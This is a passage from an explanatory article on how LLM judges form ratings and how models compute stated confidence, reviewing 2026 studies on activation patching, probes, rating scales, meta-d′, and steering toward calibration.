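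These changes hardly affected ρ, and a low ρ calls for a different scale. When the researchers moved three dialogue criteria from a 3-point to a 5-point scale, ρ rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Some of the improvement may have come from removing a contradiction, because the original prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, asks for scores of 1–5 in one place and 1–3 in another. For understandability, which stayed a yes-or-no question, no judge's ρ exceeded 0.67 with any version of the prompt. A team with a similarly low ρ could try a graded scale or drop the criterion.

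When a judge passes both checks and its estimates rise with the human scores, rescaling its ratings can correct the mismatch in scale, but it cannot raise their correlation with human ratings. That correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.5 on the text tasks. For the image judges it was close to zero, so rescaling doesn't help, and the team has to rewrite the criterion, find another judge or go back to human raters.

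## How the requested format changes a rating inside the network

The experiments on prompts and scales compare a judge's inputs with its outputs. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also look for where in the network a change of format takes effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Google's Gemma-3-12B outputs 3 when prompted to rate their similarity from 1 to 5, but "No" when prompted to judge whether they are similar.

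The same internal evaluation could produce both answers if "somewhat similar" earns a 3 and a "Yes" requires greater similarity. In Zhang and Yang's formula, the format would then change only g, the step that turns the weighted criteria into an answer, and a cut-off on the ratings would reproduce the yes-or-no answers. If the format also changes the weights, no cut-off would reproduce them. Feldhus and colleagues argue that the evaluation stays stable and the inconsistency arises in the last step. Their experiments clearly show that the two formats share components, but give weaker evidence that those components hold the same evaluation in both.

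### Copying activations from one run to another

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer adds to the values in a list of numbers called activations. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the activations at a single token. The model computes the rating from the activations at the last position in the prompt, just after a word such as "Rating:".

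Activation patching measures what one component contributes. A researcher runs the model on a good text and on a matched bad one, and saves the activations from the first run. The researcher then repeats the second run with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. The effect is

effect = (X_patched − X_bad) / (X_good − X_bad)

Here X is usually the expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the good text gets 4.2, the bad one 2.7 and the patched run 3.9, the effect is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, which means the patched component's activations are enough to restore 80% of the difference.

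Patching every connection between components separately would take too long, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates for one simple grammar task. Feldhus and colleagues therefore estimate the effects with a method called position-aware edge attribution patching. For a connection from a sending component S to a receiving component R, the basic score is

score = (S_good − S_bad) · ∇R

The gradient ∇R is how much the expected rating rises per unit of change at the receiving component. If the sending component's output differs by 0.5 units between the runs and the rating rises by 0.4 points per unit, the estimated effect is 0.2 points. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all connections.

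This is a straight-line approximation, so the researchers checked the highest-scoring connections by patching them. Restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. Such a set of connections, called a circuit, need not be the only one that works. On a small sample of ten pairs, a slower method that tests connections one at a time found a set that shared only 2–3% of its connections with the first set. The components that both methods found were also in the middle and late layers.

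### A shared part and two output paths

The study tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The models judged whether sentences were grammatical (the CoLA dataset), whether one statement followed from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences were (STS-B), how positive a customer review was (Yelp) and how helpful a chat answer was (RewardBench). Each item appeared once with a request for a 1–5 rating and once with a request for a label such as "Yes" or "No".

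Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for the rating format and one for the classification format. They call the overlap the "latent evaluator" and the parts found in only one circuit "task formatters". Much of the overlap consists of MLPs in the middle layers, at the words of the text being evaluated. In the grammar task, Gemma-3-12B's two circuits together contain 17 attention heads. Three of them, in the last three layers, belong to both circuits and pass information from the end of the question to the answer position. Nine belong only to the rating circuit and five only to the classification circuit. In the similarity task, which compares two sentences, the circuits share more heads, ten out of 25. One of the shared heads, in layer 20, responds to words in the second sentence that change its meaning relative to the first.

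In the grammar task, the rating path has a chain of heads in layers 16 to 26 that carries information from the sentence, through the instruction, towards the answer position. The classification path has no such chain and relies on a few weakly active heads in later layers. From layer 25, some MLP features in the rating run signal only that a number comes next, whatever the rating. Features that distinguish low ratings from high ones become more prominent in the last two layers. The classification path also kept working with more of its connections disabled than the rating path did.

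The shared part also affects tasks other than judging. When the researchers switched it off in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%, though switching off the same number of randomly chosen components lowered it further, to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after switching off random components, so at least in that model the "evaluator" is also needed for questions unrelated to judging.

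### Moving an evaluation into the other format

If the shared part holds an evaluation that both output paths can use, copying its activations from one format to the other should change the answer. Feldhus and colleagues tested this in both directions. They first saved the shared part's activations while the model gave a good item a high rating, then inserted them while the model classified a bad item that would normally get a "No". They counted a flip if the answer became "Yes" or its equivalent. In the reverse test, they inserted the activations from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt whose most likely rating was 3 or lower, and counted a flip if the most likely rating became 4 or 5.

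Each table cell gives two flip rates in per cent. The first is for rating activations inserted into a classification prompt, and the second is for the reverse test. A dash marks a missing result.

| | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 1 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 2 | 66 / 0 | 100 / 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 / 2 | 4 / 0 | – / 3 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 58 |
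| Gemma-3-12B | 15 / 0 | 4 / 3 | 50 / 38 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 41 / 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 5 / – |

The first test worked almost perfectly for Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks. For the other models, 16 of 19 results were below 50%, and 11 were below 10%. Six of the results are based on 26 pairs or fewer.

Inserting activations from a classification into a rating prompt rarely changed the rating. The two exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B on chat answers, where the rating changed in 58.1% of 43 pairs, and Gemma-3-12B on similarity, where it changed in 37.9% of 177. The expected rating rose for most pairs in roughly three-quarters of the model and task combinations, usually by less than 0.3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on grammar, it instead fell from 2.29 to 1.65, even though the inserted activations came from a "Yes".

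Feldhus and colleagues attribute the low flip rates to the output paths. A rating path has five possible numbers, so an inserted "Yes" can raise several of them without putting a 4 or 5 on top. The entailment task, which has three competing labels, also rarely flipped outside Qwen2.5-7B. But competing labels can't explain why Gemma-3-27B hardly ever flipped on grammar and reviews, which were yes-or-no questions. The researchers suggest that larger models have more selective output paths. They also mention the possibility that the shared components encode the evaluation differently in each format.

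Another of their experiments makes that possibility look more likely. They averaged the difference between good and bad items at the shared components, then added twice this difference while the model rated something else. This worked very well between tasks with the same format. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference computed from grammar ratings raised the average similarity rating from 2.86 to 4.95. It failed between tasks with different formats. In the same model, the difference computed from yes-or-no answers about similarity lowered the average similarity rating to 2.08, and in the other four models the largest rise across formats was from 3.04 to 3.47.

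Feldhus and colleagues interpret this failure as support for separate output paths. However, the same rating path responded strongly to a signal from a different task, and the source of the signal was the only difference. The simplest explanation is that the two formats use the same components but represent the evaluation differently within them. If so, a team can't assume that a yes-or-no judge and a 1–5 judge built on the same model would rank items in the same order.

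The high flip rates also need to be checked against a run that inserts activations from a badly rated item, which should leave a "No" unchanged. The paper reports no such run, so some of Qwen2.5-7B's flips could come from the disturbance of inserting activations rather than from the positive evaluation.

The test items were also mostly extremes, such as five-star reviews paired with one-star ones, so the circuits may not show how a judge separates a 3 from a 4. Every prompt asked for the answer straight away. A judge that writes an explanation first could behave differently, because its rating also depends on the explanation.

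### Following one error through a summary judge

In a second study, *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced the effect of a single error from the word where it occurs to the rating. They examined two small models trained as judges, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B). They had GPT-4o insert one error, such as a misspelling, a wrong tense, a wrong name or a wrong number, into each of a set of news summaries. They then patched activations from the model's run on the clean summary into its run on the damaged one.

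Both judges have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The error first has a clear effect at the changed word, in the MLPs of layers 0 to 5. In the attention heads, the effect of a wrong preposition then spreads to the next two or three words, which resembles a check of the surrounding grammar, while the effect of a wrong name or number stays on the changed word in the middle layers, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as a comparison with the article.

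In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 carries the result to the last position in the prompt, and the MLPs in later layers turn it into a rating. Prometheus spreads this routing over more layers. Its last layer also counteracts the result, while the last layer of Themis reinforces it.

The researchers switched off each of the 1,024 heads in turn to find which matter most. In Themis, 30% of the heads with a clear effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times the share expected if they were spread evenly. Switching off some of these heads moved the rating back towards that of the clean summary, so they normally lower the rating when there is an error. Switching off others moved it further away, so the rating is the net result of opposing contributions. In Prometheus, the important heads were spread more widely, with 40% of them in layers 10 to 15.

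Vasava and Jiang used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to find where the rating becomes readable. This happened at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, and the layers were the same on a second set of news summaries with a much more condensed style. In the ordinary Llama-3-8B, before training as a judge, the routing looked similar and the rating appeared at layer 28. Training a judge therefore seems to adjust a process the base model already has.

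The analysis includes only pairs whose expected rating changed by at least 0.05 points, so it leaves out errors that the judges missed. The included pairs were roughly 25–40% of those with language errors and 50–70% of those with factual errors. The analysis can therefore show how a detected error changes a rating, but not whether a missed error was registered in the early layers and lost later, or never registered at all.

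### Ten ratings of the same answer

The traces also show that a printed rating can hide a lot of uncertainty. In Themis, the probability of the final rating climbs to nearly 1 by the last layer, but in Prometheus it peaks at about 0.5 and then declines. A judge with probabilities like Prometheus's will often print a different number when asked again.

This fits the ten-sample test by Girrbach and colleagues, in which Prometheus was one of the least consistent judges. The test used 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The judges wrote feedback before each rating, so differences in the feedback also contribute to the variation in ratings.

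The ratings bunched near the top. On a 1–10 scale, Qwen2.5 70B and a specialised judge called Selene gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Moving from five points to ten reduced ties, but many remained. InternLM2.5 20B's tie rate fell from 69.0% to 33.8% of pairs, and Llama 70B still tied on 27.1%. The 10-point prompt in the paper's appendix has a ten-level rubric but still specifies "an integer between 1 and 5", which may have added some noise.

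Reading the probabilities directly can break ties without running the judge again. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 45% chance of a 7, 40% of an 8 and 15% of a 9. It gives another answer a 35% chance of a 6, 45% of a 7 and 20% of an 8. At temperature zero both get a 7, but their expected ratings are 7.70 and 6.85.

Girrbach and colleagues tested this expected rating and two other methods. One uses the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked if an answer is good, and the other uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's activations. The table shows how often each method picked the right answer in a pair, averaged over ten benchmarks. The printed ratings use the 10-point scale, with ties broken at random, and the probe column shows results for the version trained on an existing preference dataset.

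| Share of pairs correct | Printed rating | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The expected rating helped three of the judges but made Qwen3 14B worse. In a separate test of ranking 22 answers to the same prompt, Qwen3's expected ratings correlated at −0.15 with GPT-5-mini's reference ranking, compared with 0.40 for its printed ratings. Prometheus could not follow the new prompts at all. A team should therefore check the expected rating on its own judge before relying on it.

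A score that orders answers better can still match reference ratings less closely. On single answers, Phi-4's printed and expected ratings both had an average correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, while its probe reached only 0.46. The probe had learned to separate good answers from bad ones, which probably pushed its scores towards the two extremes. The probability of "yes" had the same problem. Either score would need a new cut-off if used with a fixed pass mark.

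### When the printed verdict is wrong

An expected rating uses the same final probabilities as the printed one, so it can't recover information that the last layers have lost. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested whether earlier layers contain a better judgement, using the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the more attractive answer is the worse one. Fifty open-weight judges compared two answers at a time, and the researchers averaged over both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. The verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

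Much of that gap comes from length. On this benchmark, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe can learn this rule from the labels. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%. So the activations contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect, but the difference is closer to 20 points than 40.

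This doesn't prove that the judges reached the right verdict internally and then printed the wrong one, because a probe can combine information that the judge never combined. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a preference can be predicted from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the predicted preference to reach its verdict. They show the first two but not the third. When they removed the direction in the activations that carries length bias, the bias disappeared, but agreement with human labels did not improve.

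In 34 of the 39 judges in their patching experiments, changing the activations altered the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where a lens could read it. The median depth was 58% of the way through the network for altering the verdict and 91% for reading it. Themis's rating, which first becomes readable at layer 26, may therefore depend on information already present many layers earlier.

Across eight benchmarks, the printed verdicts were right 57.7% of the time on average. Averaging the verdicts over both answer orders raised this to 62.5%, and the best probe, which reads activations, reached 72.1%. The probe's advantage varied greatly between benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, it was only 0.3 points better than the order-averaged verdict, and on a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness it was 2.7 points worse.

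The probe's gain over the printed verdict was largest where length alone predicted the human label well. Across the eight benchmarks, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of a length-only classifier, which a team can measure before training a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading activations when that accuracy exceeds about 75%, but other teams would need to check this threshold on their own data.

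The evidence is weaker for ratings of single answers. On two sets of Indian-language answers scored against a rubric, the probe did no better than the printed score. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge that sees one answer at a time can't prefer it for being longer or shorter than another. But every method's rank correlation with human scores was close to zero, between −0.053 and 0.017, and each set had only 80 human scores. The judges may have had little useful information about these answers in any layer.

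The probes also need human labels from the kind of task they will be used on. A probe trained on one benchmark failed on another when it was given no new labels. The same labels could instead be used to retrain the judge. In one comparison with 3,349 labels, the probe was right 75.3% of the time, while a fully retrained 24-billion-parameter judge was right 65.9% of the time. The researchers had not tuned the retraining, so a more careful attempt might close the gap.

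## Stated confidence: how it is computed and what the scale does to it

A model's stated confidence, like a judge's rating, has to fit the scale in the prompt. Because each answer is either right or wrong, researchers can test whether changing the scale makes the stated confidence more or less informative. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested this with six models on knowledge questions (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number. On every scale, the prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty.

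On the usual 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and the two LLaMA-4 models most often gave 90. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. A pipeline that sends answers below 80% confidence to a human would therefore miss many of Gemini's mistakes.

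Gemini's accuracy over all the questions was 78%, so an answer marked 100 was hardly more likely to be right than any other. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. So many answers tied at 100 that, with each tie counted as half, the AUROC could not exceed 0.64 on any of the three datasets, even if the remaining reports separated right from wrong perfectly. The paper's discrimination figures therefore need some caution, but its counts of reported values don't depend on them.

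### What meta-d′ measures

Dai and Wang's main measure, meta-d′, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception. In these experiments, a person decides whether a faint signal was present and then rates how sure they are. d′ measures how well the decisions separate signal from no signal. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person used all the evidence behind their decisions to rate their confidence. The efficiency ratio, meta-d′ / d′, is 1 when the ratings reflect all of that evidence and lower when some is lost. It allows a fair comparison between people who differ in skill at the task.

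For language models, Dai and Wang pick a threshold and count every report above it as high confidence. If H is the share of correct answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a model gives high confidence to 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its meta-d′ is Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. A model that gives high confidence more often, with shares of 90% and 47%, has almost the same meta-d′, 1.36, because it separates right from wrong about equally well. A model that gives the same confidence to every answer has a meta-d′ of 0.

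The efficiency ratio is harder to interpret here, so meta-d′ is the safer figure. In human experiments, d′ is computed from the decisions and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. Dai and Wang's formulas compute both from the confidence reports, so at a single threshold the ratio would always be 1. The reported ratios range from 0.40 to 0.97, so the calculation must have used different thresholds or a different formula.

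### Coarser scales

Dai and Wang repeated the experiment on four coarser scales and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. They converted all reports to a 0-to-1 range before calculating the averages below.

| Scale | Meta-d′ | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale, though the gain was sometimes small. For example, GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 on the 0–100 scale to 1.92 on the 0–20 scale. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the difference came from the confidence reports.

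The 21 points of the 0–20 scale correspond exactly to the multiples of five on 0–100, and 94.2% of GPT-5.2's reports on 0–100 were already multiples of five, so the 0–20 scale does not offer finer distinctions than the models already made. But GPT-5.2 used the points more evenly on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, the entropy of its reports, a measure of their variety, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, which is like going from about three equally common values to about seven. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text. The models' token probabilities show the same preference, but that does not establish where it came from.

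The choice of threshold may explain part of the pattern in the table. Dai and Wang used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 exceeds either threshold. Scores of 19 and 20 exceed 0.9 on the 0–20 scale, as do scores from 91 upwards on the 0–100 scale. The same degree of confidence can therefore count as high on one scale and not on another. AUROC needs no threshold, but the paper reports it only for 0–100.

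Bunched reports also make calibration error sensitive to the choice of bins. For the same reports, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. On the 0–20 scale, the two methods gave 0.054 and 0.048. A team trying the 0–20 scale should look at a histogram of the reports on its own questions and set new cut-offs, since an 18 out of 20 may not mean the same as a 90.

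### Raised lower bounds and odd ranges

Moving the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20 made little difference, but moving it to 60 lowered meta-d′ for every model. GPT-5.2's fell from 1.84 to 1.38, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 1.22 to 0.85. The models' reports also bunched even more tightly near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned about 12 points on the 0–100 scale but only about 3 points on the 60–100 scale. A model that adjusted correctly to the new scale would have spread its reports over the range from 60 to 100, and one that ignored the new minimum would have kept giving the same numbers.

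Unusual ranges weakened the preference for round numbers without removing it. On 0–73, between 71% and 83% of reports were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 permitted numbers are. Meta-d′ fell for every model, to 1.71 for GPT-5.2. The range 3–38 was worse, with 9% to 21% of reports falling clearly outside it. Even changing the range from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the efficiency ratio by 0.02 for all six models, which suggests that 100 has a special role as the familiar number for certainty.

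### Asking without a number

A prompt can also ask for confidence in words, or ask the model to act on it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three formats on factual and maths questions, using five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

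A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and passing earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so a model should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. Of 15,000 numeric confidence reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but the same model passed in 26.8% of those 13,121 cases. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions to answer or pass, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

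The bunching near 100 partly explains the low correlations, because reports that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the model's underlying assessment changed with the format, but they do mean that a threshold set for one format can't be used for another.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that calibrated confidence labels had a lower ECE than sampling ten answers and measuring how far they agree (0.037 versus 0.070 on the same 842 questions). But the sampling method had twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. The labels' ECE was low because their calibrated values stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

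*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats confidence reports stuck at the top of the scale as invalid before any attempt at calibration. These reports have lost resolution, which recalibration cannot restore. Training does not automatically restore it either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that confidence stayed on a few high values even when training rewarded calibration.

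### Where the number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence before the prompt requests it or only then. Their main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model first answered a question. A second prompt showed the question and answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model named a class.

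The order matters because a language model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The line break comes before the request, so the activations there cannot depend on the request. If the model computed its confidence only after the request, changing those activations in a way specific to confidence should have no effect on the confidence it states.

The researchers first tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. Their direction was the average activation from 25 high-confidence trials minus the average from 25 low-confidence trials. Adding this direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30–35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

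In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which left the model nothing to assess, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence, with the greatest recovery at layer 25. Restoring them at the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only in later layers. In the reverse test, called noising, the researchers kept the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average. This partly disrupted the model's confidence reports, so the model normally makes some use of what is stored there.

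These results could also mean that the line break stores the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. In a swap experiment that tested this, inserting activations from a low-confidence question into the run for a high-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. Every swap used activations from an unrelated question, so unrelated content alone cannot explain the difference.

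Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of reports, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. So the confidence signal goes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

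This can't be the only route, because blocking it left most reports intact. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no clear effect, perhaps because the signal also passed through the instructions in between. The prompt also began with a line introducing a question and an answer that the model had given earlier. That line may have encouraged some evaluation, so the experiment doesn't fully show that the same signal forms in an ordinary chat.

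### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether stated confidence simply repeats the probabilities with which the model generated its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and noising the activations at the position just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

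Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The extra variance shows that stated confidence contains something beyond token probability, but not necessarily information about accuracy, since a tendency to state higher confidence on some topics would also add variance. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

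The signal also did not make the reports very stable. In the first run, the confidence instructions came before the question, and the model wrote the answer itself. In the second, the answer was already in the prompt and the instructions followed it. The two sets of confidence reports correlated at only 0.63, so each set explained about 40% of the variance in the other. The model picked its most probable token each time, which rules out random sampling as the main cause of the differences.

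The main pattern also appeared with a 0–100 scale, with knowledge and maths questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, noising the line break had no effect. Its confidence could also be read from the last token of the written reasoning, and that token may have served as a backup.

### Confidence and accuracy in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a much weaker connection between confidence and accuracy. They trained two probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, one to predict how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts and the other to predict its stated confidence. On new questions, the first explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%.

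Each probe reads a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its own accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence.

A cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Quantities on perpendicular axes can also be correlated, as height and weight are on an ordinary chart. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions each for confidence and accuracy, and the results are better evidence of separation. Removing all ten confidence directions left 72–96% of the accuracy probe's explained variance intact. The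 directions for one quantity explained less than 6% of the variance in the other.

The timing of the confidence question limits what we can conclude from this. The prompt told the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it. The model had no answer to evaluate, so the process that Kumaran and colleagues traced from the answer to the line break could not take place.

Miao and Ungar also computed the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two differences reached +0.26 when the model was prompted only for its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it was prompted for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's confidence. But in the printed prompt the rating comes before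 the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore could not have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

### Steering confidence towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar then used steering to correct the reports. They obtained a confidence direction by adding notes to the prompt, some telling the model to be extremely uncertain and others encouraging it to trust itself. On maths problems, pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this direction raised its average confidence from 45% to 86%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 18%. A direction obtained from maths problems also worked on other subjects, though only weakly in Qwen2.5-7B.

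For each new problem, the researchers took a target confidence from the accuracy probe and chose the steering strength that should produce it. They averaged the resulting confidence over 50 samples. ECE on the maths problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

The improvement shows that the probe's estimates are useful and that steering can make the model repeat them. It doesn't show that the model has learned to use its own estimate, because the probe supplies the target from outside. The paper doesn't compare steering with the simpler option of reporting the probe's number directly, which a team with access to the activations could do.

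### A circuit for inflated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a question and then give a confidence score from 0 to 99. They replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply and traced the connections responsible.

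In Qwen, the main components behind the preference for high numbers were MLPs in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of about 528,000, removed 75–79% of this preference on two sets of factual questions. The main components were largely the same on all three datasets.

A control experiment suggests a different interpretation of this circuit. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement, and the average results are below.

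| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model lost confidence whichever answer replaced its own, so the circuit was not detecting whether the answer was true. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit makes the model confident in what it said. But the model had chosen none of the four replacements and probably gave them a lower token probability, which could also explain the drop in confidence, and the controls don't distinguish between the two explanations.

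The result also depends on which cases are selected. For other wrong answers, inserting the truth raised confidence, and the circuit for those cases shared none of its ten main components with the original circuit. The original circuit therefore explains one common kind of overconfidence, not every confidence report. It also shared only three of its ten main components with the circuit Qwen used to retrieve the fact itself.

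Steering the ten main components in Llama reduced ECE on one dataset of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.020. Slightly weaker steering gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161, so the last gain in calibration came with worse discrimination. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network. It outperformed steering in all four of the paper's comparisons, though it needed labelled answers to fit the curve.

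### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the two studies measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues explain how a model turns its assessment of a finished answer into a confidence report, while Miao and Ungar measure a forecast the model makes before it answers. Similarly, a person might predict an exam result badly but judge a completed answer rather well.

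The circuit study concerns finished answers, so it is closer to the work on Gemma. The two accounts are compatible if the signal at the line break encodes the model's rating of how acceptable the answer is. Such a signal would contain information beyond token probability, and it could still be high for a wrong answer that the model rated as acceptable.

The two groups disagree about how good this assessment is. Kumaran and colleagues call it sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe their circuit as largely insensitive to correctness. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows at least some sensitivity in that model, but Gemma is nine times larger than the models in the circuit study, and Zhao and colleagues searched only among wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues can decode correctness from the line break, but a probe can find information that the model does not use when it reports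 its confidence. A useful test would check whether the part of the line-break signal that affects stated confidence still predicts correctness after accounting for token probability.

### Confidence over a five-turn conversation

If a model assesses the text of its own answer, a longer conversation gives it more text to assess. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence changes when it keeps elaborating on its own answers. Each conversation began with a question, followed by four neutral requests, such as for more detail or for the main reasons. In a control condition, the model answered the same question in five separate sessions.

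Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points between the first turn and the fifth (p = 0.029). GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed by 0.1. Across the separate sessions, Claude's confidence fell by 0.4 points, so ordinary variation between sessions probably doesn't explain the decline across turns.

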